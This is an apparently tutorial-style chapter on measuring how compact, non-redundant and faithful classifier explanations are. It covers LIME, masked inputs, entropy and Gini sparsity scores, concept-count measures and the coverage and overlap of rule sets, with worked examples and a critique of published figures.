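# Measuring whether model explanations are compact, non-redundant and faithful

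## Classifiers, explanations and masked inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph "bird" or "dog", a film review "positive" or "negative", or a loan application "approve" or "deny". Many classifiers are now neural networks, and a reader can't tell from their learned numbers why a particular photograph was labelled "bird". A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to show why, made after training and without changing the classifier. It usually identifies the parts of the input that mattered.

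A developer may use such explanations to check whether a classifier relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. In the United States, a creditor who denies a loan must also state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these denial notices as their test case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, because a lender with an opaque classifier needs an explanation method to produce the reasons, and a wrong explanation could hide an unlawful ground for the denial.

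Researchers have often given checking explanations less priority than producing them. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable.

An input is a list of $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, where a feature may be a pixel, a word, a region of an image or an entry on a form. The classifier returns a probability for every class, but an explanation concerns one class at a time, so $f(x)$ will mean the probability of that class alone. The class stays fixed when the input changes, so if masking half a photograph changes the prediction from "bird" to "dog", $f$ is still the probability of "bird". $S$ stands for a set of features, and $\bar{S}$ for all the others.

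### Forms of explanation

An attribution map $\phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d)$ scores each feature by how much it contributed to the decision. In many methods, a negative score means the feature counted against the class. For images, people usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture.

One widely used way to get such scores is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It first cuts the input into pieces a person can recognise: words for a text, patches of similar pixels for an image. It then makes thousands of variants of the input, each with a random set of pieces missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally it fits a linear model $g$, which adds up one weight per piece present, by minimising

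$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which pieces it still has, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the variant gets further from the original. The linear model may give at most $K$ pieces a non-zero weight, and these weights are the explanation. The same paper describes SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing a few varied explanations to show a user. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

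A selection is cruder than a map because it is only a set $S$ of features given as the reason for the decision, without scores. Work on text usually calls it a rationale. Any map can be turned into a selection by keeping the $k$ features with the highest scores, which is convenient because many tests accept only selections. But this discards the differences between scores, so a map with nearly all its weight on one word and a map that spreads its weight evenly give the same selection if they rank the words alike. The selection also depends on the choice of $k$. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, sets $k$ to the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset. This is a sensible default, though it makes the number of features used to test the classifier's reliance depend on how much text people tend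 to mark.

If-then rules are a third form of explanation. An example is "if the review contains *dull* and *overlong*, the class is negative". Unlike a map or a selection, a rule applies to every data point that meets its condition, so we can measure what share of the data it covers.

Explanations can also refer to named concepts instead of input features. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measure how sensitive the class "zebra" is to stripes. The analyst collects example images of "striped" and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal activity on those images from its activity on random ones. This gives a direction in the network's internal space that represents stripes. The score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra". Because any random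 set of images also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs.

When a classifier predicts from a list of named concepts, one can switch concepts off much as one masks parts of an image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports classifying again after keeping only the concepts that contributed most, or after removing only those. In both tests, the top concepts mattered more than the same number of concepts drawn at random from those that had contributed positively.

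### The masked input

Nearly everything that follows depends on masking inputs. Given an input $x$ and a set of features $S$, the masked input $x_S$ keeps the features in $S$ at their original values and replaces all the others with values meant to carry no information. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019), the source of this notation, replaces each masked feature with its average over the data. Other options include zeros, grey patches and random draws, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

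The probability of the class is $f(x_S)$ when the classifier receives only the selection $S$, and $f(x_{\bar{S}})$ when it receives everything except $S$. Keeping every feature gives $x$ itself, and keeping none gives the fully masked input $x_\varnothing$, for which the probability need not be zero. Carter and colleagues use a threshold $\tau$ and classify the input as "bird" whenever $f(x) \geq \tau$. Their method returns no selection when the fully masked input already meets the threshold, because "bird" is then the classifier's default output and it is hard to say what about this photograph was responsible.

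Many explanation methods also use masking. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, including LIME, all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model output they examine and how they summarise the changes. Explanation methods and the tests used to evaluate them therefore often rely on the same operations. A method that masks with grey patches may well do better on a test that does the same, but that advantage is weak evidence of how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs.

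### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the classifier reached its decision. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a case where a faithful explanation seems implausible. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For a husky that the classifier had called a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Someone grading explanations by whether they made sense would give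 this one a low score, because snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but it correctly showed what the classifier relied on. The explanations also helped people judge the classifier. Before seeing them, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The gap also appears in measurements by DeYoung and colleagues, who compared several ways of scoring the words of film reviews for the same classifier. They measured how well the scores picked out the words that people had marked as evidence. They also measured how far the predicted probability fell when the top-scored words were deleted, averaged over several selection sizes.

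| Scores from | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: fall on deletion | Sentence pairs: agreement with people | Sentence pairs: fall on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much each word feeds into the next step. On film reviews, they matched people's choices far better than LIME, which was hardly better than chance, yet deleting LIME's words hurt the prediction more. On the sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other, LIME did better on both measures. An explanation can therefore be both plausible and faithful, but its agreement with people's choices doesn't show whether it is faithful.

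Explanations normally can't be compared with a correct reference, because nobody understands the classifier well enough to write one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood it well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Evidence marked by humans can't serve as the reference, because it records why a person would give the answer, and an explanation must also account for the classifier's mistakes. Explanations can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

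More recent work on language models starts from the same position. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats true explanations as unobservable in practice. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the available faithfulness tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Researchers have constructed some exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input, so that anyone could read off the features in use. LIME, limited to naming ten features, recovered on average more than 90 percent of the features the models used. A greedy method that removed one feature at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature often doesn't change a tree's output. This is good evidence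 about small, readable models, but it is an assumption that the results carry over to large networks, where people most want explanations.

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, we can only test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what should happen if the explanation were faithful and checking whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always find one.

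### Three questions and their trivial winners

Most numerical scores for explanations measure whether the explanation is small, whether its parts repeat one another, or whether the classifier depends on what the explanation names (faithfulness). Nauta and colleagues group the first two under compactness and ask that explanations be "sparse, short and not redundant" because people can only take in so much.

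A selection of features can score perfectly on compactness, non-redundancy or faithfulness and still explain nothing. The empty selection is the smallest possible and contains no repetition. Any single feature, however irrelevant, also makes a selection without repetition. For faithfulness, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) points out that the whole input counts as sufficient for any classifier and any input, because the prediction cannot change when nothing is masked. Lists of formal requirements have the same weakness. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that a group of axioms, including validity, coherence and irreducibility, can all be satisfied at once, using an explainer that answers every question with the empty set.

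So a score for size means little without a score for dependence beside it. Bassan and colleagues build the pairing into training. Their network outputs a selection along with its prediction, and the quantity it minimises is

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the terms penalise wrong predictions, selections that fail to preserve the prediction, and large selections. Without the last term, they note, training drifts towards large selections. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set how much faithfulness a smaller selection is worth, and no theory supplies them. Comparing selections of equal size avoids the need for such an exchange rate, at the price of fixing the size in advance.

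Saying that a prediction depends on the selected features can mean either that it needs them or that they are enough for it, as Shanklin and colleagues observe. They prove that standard tests of these two meanings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Even a very small classifier can show how the meanings differ.

### A bird classifier with six regions

Suppose a photograph of a bird divides into six equal regions: head, wing, tail, sky, branch and border. Each region has the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is masked. An invented classifier computes the probability of "bird" as

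$$f(x) = 0.05 + 0.85 \times \max(\text{head},\ \text{wing} \times \text{tail}) + 0.05 \times \text{sky}.$$

The full photograph gives 0.95 and the fully masked one gives 0.05.

The large term switches on if the head is visible or if the wing and tail are both visible. When the head is masked, the wing or tail alone has no effect. Meeting both conditions adds nothing over meeting one. The sky contributes a little, as it might if the training photographs of birds contained a lot of it. Branch and border do not appear in the formula, so an explanation that names either is wrong, even if a branch looks natural in a picture of a bird.

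We know this classifier's formula, so we can check explanations against it, which we can't do with real classifiers. No set of six weights, added up as in LIME, can reproduce its output for all 64 patterns of visible and masked regions, because the effect of showing the wing depends on whether the tail and the head are visible.

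## Measuring how compact an explanation is

An explanation of the six-region bird photograph could consist of the head alone, the wing and tail together, or a score for each of the six regions. The first two are easy to compare for size, since they contain one region and two. The third has no obvious size. We could count only the scores large enough to matter, or measure how unevenly the scores are spread across the regions.

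### Counting features

The size of a selection $S$ is either the number of features in it, $|S|$, which runs from 0 to $d$, or the share $|S|/d$, which runs from 0 to 1. Neither measure depends on the classifier, so {branch} and {head} get the same score even though the bird classifier does not use the branch. The count can also reflect a limit the user chose. For example, a LIME explanation may name five pieces only because its user set the limit at five.

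Many attribution maps contain few exact zeros, so counting their non-zero scores would be uninformative. The usual remedy is a threshold. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, present PACE, a method that explains image classifiers through concepts it discovers, and measure sparsity as the share of scores close to zero:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\bigl(|\phi_i| < \epsilon\bigr).$$

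The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each score that meets the condition. The scores are first rescaled to add up to 1, and $\epsilon$ is set to $0.1/d$, a tenth of the score each feature would get if all were equal. The result runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more compact. It doesn't depend on how far a score lies above the threshold, so a map with one dominant score and all the others just above the threshold gets 0, the same as a map whose scores are all equal.

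An explanation can also have a larger share of its scores below the threshold and still have more scores above it. On flower photographs, the share below was 0.54 for LIME and 0.48 for PACE, but LIME scored 768 features and PACE 100. That left about 353 scores above the threshold for LIME and 52 for PACE. LIME's scores were also a poor guide to the prediction. When Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the classifier's label from the scores alone, it was right 6 percent of the time with LIME's scores and 80 percent with PACE's.

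Readers have to check whether a higher or lower "sparsity" means a more compact explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) also reports a "sparsity", but it counts the scores above a threshold, so a lower figure is more compact.

### Entropy, the Gini index and half the total

Other measures use all the scores and need no threshold. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn the scores into shares of the total and take the entropy of the shares:

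$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight and $\ln d$ when all features have the same weight. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and $e^H$ is the number of equally scored features that would have the same entropy. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for classifiers of graphs such as molecules, uses entropy because it works for selections as well as maps. If $k$ selected features are treated as equal, their entropy is $\ln k$. The formula uses only the shares, so entropy does not depend on the sign of the scores, their overall size or which features have them.

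The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, takes the same input. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest, $v_1$, to largest, $v_d$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{k} k\,v_k}{d\sum_{k} v_k} - \frac{d+1}{d}.$$

The index is 0 for an even map and $1 - 1/d$ for a map with a single non-zero score, so here a higher value means a more compact map. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses it to compare classifiers, with the hypothesis that training a network on inputs altered to mislead it gives more concentrated maps than penalising large weights does, at similar accuracy. This comparison works because the attribution method stays fixed. If the method changed too, a high index could mean either that the classifier relies on few features or that the method exaggerates the differences between them.

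A third measure is the smallest share of cells (small patches of single frames) that holds half of the total absolute score. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) report it for READ, their method for explaining video classifiers. Random scores get 29.3 percent, so that is a better reference point for an uninformative map than 50 percent. READ's maps need 1.9 to 2.8 percent, depending on the dataset, and those of an older method, MambaLRP, need 6.6 to 8.6 percent. But when Trędowicz and colleagues ranked all cells together and tested the rankings by masking, MambaLRP was more faithful for every dataset and model size. They acknowledge that concentration does not establish faithfulness.

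### A more compact map with nothing new in it

Suppose four features have scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring the scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The new scores contain no information that wasn't in the originals, and they rank the features in the same order, but the explanation is now more compact by every measure in the table. The last column keeps the original scores and adds four features that score zero.

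| Measure | Original scores | Squared and rescaled | Original plus four zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores below 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (lower is more compact) | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Entropy divided by $\ln d$ (lower is more compact) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Share of features holding half the total (lower is more compact) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

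In $e^H$ terms, squaring shrinks the explanation from 3.6 equivalent features to 2.9. Higher powers would shrink it further, towards 1.

Some published methods include steps that work somewhat like this. READ multiplies each cell's score by a power of how well the network's layers agree about that cell, which Trędowicz and colleagues name as one of two steps that make the maps sparse. Unlike squaring, this can change the ranking. When they masked cells with the clip's average colour, lowering the power from 2 to 1 improved all six faithfulness scores. When they dropped the cells from the input instead, lowering it improved the rankings of frames but worsened the rankings of patches. The extra concentration from the higher power therefore helped only the patch rankings, and only in the second test.

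### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

One difficulty shown in the table is that compactness scores can depend on input length. The four added zeros could represent words that don't affect the classifier's output. They leave entropy unchanged but raise the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.63, so adding such words to a review makes its explanation score as more compact on the Gini index.

Entropy also depends on the size of the features. If a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16, a map that spreads all its weight evenly over one patch has an entropy of 0 over patches and $\ln 256$, about 5.5 nats, over pixels. The Gini index is 0.995 either way. A finer grid therefore changes entropy but not the Gini index, while padding with zeros does the opposite. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalises entropy to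 make inputs with different numbers of features comparable. The usual normalisation, dividing by $\ln d$, fixes the range at 0 to 1, but the result then changes in both cases. It falls from 0.92 to 0.62 with the added zeros and rises from 0 to 0.51 when pixels replace patches.

Analysts must also decide how to handle negative scores. If the last two of the four scores were −0.2 and −0.1, taking absolute values would still give an entropy of 1.28 nats, while dropping the negative scores would give 0.68. Signs also matter when analysts combine maps. Bhatt and colleagues average the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with entropy 0, and get (−0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features. Because averaging tends to reduce error but can raise entropy, they designed procedures that move towards the average only while entropy falls.

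In some papers, the range of the score varies between inputs. Sun computes complexity over a top-$k$ list, where $k$ depends on how many explanations a second method produced for the same text, so the highest possible entropy also varies. Paired inputs avoid much of this problem. Two of the datasets that Dhaini and colleagues use consist of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", so length and wording barely vary within a pair. This makes differences in the Gini index between the male and female versions meaningful, and they found significant differences in compactness.

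### Counting what it takes to recover the output

Unlike the measures so far, effective complexity involves running the classifier again. It is the smallest number of important features one must keep for the expected loss to stay within a tolerance, and it ranges from 0 to $d$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of properties that explanations can have, takes this definition from Nguyen and Martínez.

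Suppose we allow the bird classifier's output to fall by up to 0.1 from 0.95. A map that ranks the head first has an effective complexity of 1, because the head alone gives 0.90. A map that ranks branch, border, wing and head in that order has an effective complexity of 4. If the tolerance is only 0.01, the first map's selection must also include the sky. Only the ranking matters, so squaring the scores changes nothing, and a map that ranks irrelevant features highly gets a higher effective complexity. But the result now depends on the tolerance and on what replaces the masked regions. The measure also adds features in the map's own order, so it may not find the smallest sufficient selection.

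*DocXEval* uses the same name for the fewest top-scored features sufficient to *influence* the output, which it tests by perturbing each group of features. This can give a very different answer. If we mask one region of the bird image at a time, only masking the sky has any effect, because the head compensates for a missing wing or tail, and the wing and tail compensate for a missing head.

Counting is simpler for concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict from named concepts, because their output is a weighted sum. The model scores how strongly each concept is present, then adds up the scores with a weight for each class. The sum is the class's logit, which the model later converts to a probability. These explanations are part of the classifier rather than post-hoc, but the same measures apply. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which discovers concepts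 inside an image model and then names them, counts how many concepts it takes to reach 0.9 of the logit, averaged over images.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, propose the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For one image and one class, let $u_j$ be the absolute value of concept $j$'s score times its weight, and let $u_{(s)}$ be the $s$-th largest of these. The count is

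$$\min\Bigl\{k : \sum_{s=1}^{k} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{j} u_j \Bigr\},$$

with $\tau = 0.95$ in their experiments, and NCC is its average over images and classes. An NCC of 5 means that five concepts on average account for at least 95 percent of the total contribution.

The two counts can differ widely. Suppose four concepts contribute 5, 3, −2 and −2, for a logit of 4. The first concept alone exceeds 0.9 of the logit. With absolute values, the total is 12 and the three largest add up to 10, so it takes all four to reach 0.9 of the total. The absolute version seems to be the better description, since evidence against the class also affected the logit. However, NCC averages over every class by default, so on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, nearly all of the average concerns classes that the model did not predict. De Santis and colleagues mention counting only the predicted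 class as an alternative.

### Few concepts per image, or few altogether

An explanation can use few concepts for each image while drawing on a huge vocabulary across all images. Wang and colleagues use "sparsity" to mean few concepts per image and "parsimony" to mean a small vocabulary overall, and give two small examples to show the difference.

In the first example, there are four concepts, and three images have the concept scores (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each image uses a single concept, so the explanations are sparse. They are not parsimonious, because the fourth concept is the average of the other three and no image uses it. In the second example, there are three concepts, and three images have the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). None of the concepts is redundant, but every image uses two of them.

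Measuring sparsity as the share of near-zero scores also has a flaw, because a redundant concept can improve the result. In the first example, the share is 3/4 for every image with the useless fourth concept and 2/3 without it. Entropy is 0 in both cases.

Researchers often choose an explanation's parsimony in advance. Wang and colleagues set the number of concepts to 100 after preliminary runs showed that fewer missed significant content and more introduced redundancy. The attribution methods they compared against had 768 concepts because that is the width of the network's internal representation.

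The same distinction motivates NCC. An earlier measure, the number of effective concepts, counts the non-zero weights per class in the final layer. With three classes, a limit of five per class allows at most 15 concepts in total. De Santis and colleagues object that a class may need many concepts because its images vary, even if any one image needs only a few. Pineapples, for example, may be shown peeled or growing in a field. NCC doesn't limit the total number of concepts. Their ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts and can still average five per decision. That is concise for someone checking one prediction, but not for someone trying to understand the whole model.

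### What fewer concepts cost in accuracy

Forcing a concept model to use fewer concepts usually makes it less accurate. De Santis and colleagues trained several kinds of concept model at matched NCC levels and report accuracy at an NCC of 5 and average accuracy over levels 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Accuracies for three of them appear below, in percent, for a dataset of 200 bird species and for ImageNet. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model.

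| Model | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 71.1 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Rao and colleagues (larger version) | 48.1 | 66.2 | 60.2 | 70.0 |

The ordinary networks they started from reached 76.7 percent accuracy on birds and 76.2 percent on ImageNet. Accuracy rises with NCC and the average includes level 5, so the gap between 5 and 30 concepts is wider than the gap between 5 concepts and the average in the table.

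Rao and colleagues reported that their models could use very few concepts per decision with only a small loss of accuracy, but the table shows the same kind of model losing about ten points on ImageNet. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one counts the concepts needed to reach 0.9 of the signed logit and the other counts those needed to reach 0.95 of the absolute contributions. How few concepts a model can use without losing much accuracy clearly depends on how they are counted.

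A short explanation can also be meaningless. In one existing method, annotators (in practice, an object detector) label each concept only on images of the class it belongs to, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in this method with random words, and the model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on birds with explanations only one or two words long (an NCC of about 1.5). With their own method, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but similar accuracy from about 10 upwards. This is a good reason to compare concept models at low counts, where the meaning of the concepts has some effect on accuracy.

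### Whether people understand smaller explanations better

Nauta and colleagues, Bhatt and colleagues, and Sun all want compact explanations because people can take in only a limited amount of information. Rathee and colleagues state that shorter explanations are easier to analyse, but they don't test this. They regard trials with people as the ideal and present their benchmark as a quick check to run first.

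The premise is plausible at the extremes, since a reader can take in three scores but not 353. It gives much less support to the measures themselves. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity, and there is no evidence above that a reader would find the squared map, at 1.08 nats, easier than the original at 1.28.

User studies often don't test whether people find more compact explanations easier to follow. Rao and colleagues asked 22 participants whether the images for each concept had something in common and whether the concept's name fitted, but not whether five concepts were easier to follow than fifty. Experiments on sets of if-then rules test this more directly, because researchers can vary the number and length of the rules. Those results may not apply to heatmaps, since people read rules one by one but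 take in a picture at a glance. For example, a single connected patch of 256 pixels may be easier to grasp than ten scattered pixels.

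## Coverage and overlap of rules and of sets of explanations

For a set of if-then rules, we can measure how much of the data the rules account for and how often two rules apply to the same case. Papers usually call the first measure "coverage", but they also use the word for two other things.

Data coverage is the share of data points to which at least one rule applies. Feature coverage is the share of features, or of important features, that a set of explanations mentions. For images, coverage can also mean the share of the picture's area that an explanation selects. In a dataset of adults, a single rule with the condition "age is at least 18" has full data coverage but very low feature coverage. High data coverage is usually good, but a large selected area only means that the explanation is less compact. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports the share of features that its generated rules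 use, which is 100 percent on six of eight datasets and 64.8 percent on one with 23 features. It adds that this share is not itself an interpretability score, since a smaller and more focused rule set may be easier to inspect.

### Cover and overlap in decision sets

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives the standard definitions of coverage and overlap for rules. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules that each predict a class on their own. If no rule applies to a data point, the set assigns a default label, which in the paper's experiments is the most common class. If several rules apply, a tie-breaking procedure picks one. Decision sets are themselves classifiers, but the same measures work for rules that explain another classifier.

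The cover of a rule $r$ is the set of data points that meet its condition, whatever their true class. The overlap of two rules is the set of points in both covers. For a set $R$ of rules and $N$ data points,

$$\text{Fraction Overlap} = \frac{2}{|R|(|R|-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|\text{cover}(r_i) \cap \text{cover}(r_j)|}{N},$$

$$\text{Fraction Uncovered} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\bigcup_{r \in R} \text{cover}(r)\Bigr|.$$

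Fraction Overlap is the share of the data that two rules both cover, averaged over all pairs of rules. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The paper writes the sum over $i \le j$, which includes each rule's overlap with itself. The measure could then reach its stated lower bound of 0 only if no rule covered any data, so the intended sum must be over $i < j$.

Suppose there are ten loan applications, numbered 1 to 10. Rule A applies to applications 1–5, rule B to 4–7 and rule C to 7–9. A and B share two applications, B and C share one, and A and C share none. Fraction Overlap is $(0.2 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.1$. Fraction Uncovered is also 0.1, because only application 10 meets no condition. (With the sum as printed, Fraction Overlap would be 0.5.)

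Three of the ten applications (4, 5 and 7) meet two conditions each, so the share of ambiguous cases is 30 percent, three times Fraction Overlap. Adding a fourth rule that applies only to application 10 increases the number of rule pairs from three to six, which halves Fraction Overlap to 0.05, although the same three applications are still ambiguous.

Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, warn that pairwise averages can hide overlap when many rules are small. They also count the data points that meet more than one rule's condition. On one dataset of 16,348 records, the rules from CN2, an older algorithm, had an average pairwise distance of 0.98, where 1 means no overlap, but 13,052 records met the conditions of more than one rule.

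### MUSE and the count of extra rationales

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) turns these ideas into scores for post-hoc explanations. Its method, MUSE, takes a dataset labelled by an opaque classifier and learns rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules describe how the classifier labels people in that group. Users can choose which features define the groups. The learning procedure rewards agreement with the classifier, high cover and low overlap, and limits the number and width of the rules.

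For MUSE, cover is the number of data points that satisfy at least one rule. The overlap score is

$$\text{ruleoverlap}(R) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} |\text{cover}(r_i) \cap \text{cover}(r_j)| .$$

The text describes this as the number of rationales beyond the first that the explanation gives for each data point, but the formula includes every pair of rules twice. A point that matches $k$ rules therefore adds $k(k-1)$ to the sum, although it has only $k-1$ rationales beyond the first. In the loan example, the sum is 6, but there are only 3 extra rationales. A point that matches four rules would add 12 instead of 3. The formula may still be a sensible penalty during training, since it discourages having many rules cover the same points.

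Neither cover nor overlap depends on what the classifier predicts. A single rule that applies to every input has full cover and no overlap, but its label can still differ from the classifier's for half the data. MUSE therefore also counts the data points where the rules and the classifier give different labels.

### Published scores and how tuning shaped them

The decision-set paper compares four rule learners on the medical records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. Two of the learners, Bayesian decision lists and CBA, produce decision lists, which are ordered chains of "if", "else if" and a final "else".

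| Method | Rules | Average rule length | Share of classes described | Fraction Overlap | Fraction Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 12 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian decision list | 11 | 8.46 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CBA | 32 | 8.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.78 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The decision set scores well partly because of how it was tuned. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose its settings to maximise predictive performance subject to limits that included an overlap of at most 0.10 and an uncovered share of at most 0.15. The decision lists automatically score zero on overlap because each rule in a list applies only to points that no earlier rule covers.

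The value of 0.09 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. The paper reports that the default label or the tie-break decided at most 22 percent of cases on any dataset. Since 13 percent of patients matched no rule, at most about 9 percent can have matched more than one. The pairwise average could then reach 0.09 only if each of those patients matched all twelve rules. The table more likely gives the share of patients who matched more than one rule.

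Removing parts of the learning objective one at a time gives better evidence about what reduces overlap. Removing the overlap terms raised overlap from 0.09 to 0.16 and hardly changed predictive performance (AUC fell from 61.2 to 61.0, where 50 is chance). Dropping the reward for describing every class gave the lowest overlap, 0.01, but the resulting decision set had no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. Dropping the reward for conciseness also reduced overlap, to 0.04, but roughly doubled the length of the rules. Low overlap can therefore come from leaving a class out or from making rules longer and narrower.

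In the MUSE experiments, rules that explained a five-layer neural network had an overlap of 1 to 2 percent and a cover of 95 to 98 percent, whether they came from MUSE or from ordinary decision sets fitted to the network's labels. The tuning limited both measures, because it stopped when the rules covered less than 95 percent of the validation data or when more than 5 percent of the data matched several rules.

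The two papers also treat decision lists differently. The earlier one counts points that reach the final "else" clause as uncovered, which is why the Bayesian list has 18 percent of points uncovered. The MUSE paper counts those points as covered, so every decision list has full coverage, and the same list could score 0 percent uncovered.

### What readers could do with the rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested decision sets on 47 students in a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the decision set or the Bayesian decision list learned from the medical data. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis under the rules, and wrote descriptions of the patients to whom the rules assign two of the diseases.

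| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Written descriptions judged correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

The gap in the written task is very large. People using the list often forgot that a rule applies only when none of the rules above it does. The time taken to write a correct description is less certain, because it is based only on correct answers, and the list group probably wrote fewer than ten of them.

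This is good evidence that unordered rules are easier to read than ordered ones, but it does not show that low overlap helps. People understood the decision list much less well than the decision set, even though the list had no overlap and the set had some. To test the effect of overlap, researchers would need to compare decision sets of similar size that differ in how often their rules overlap.

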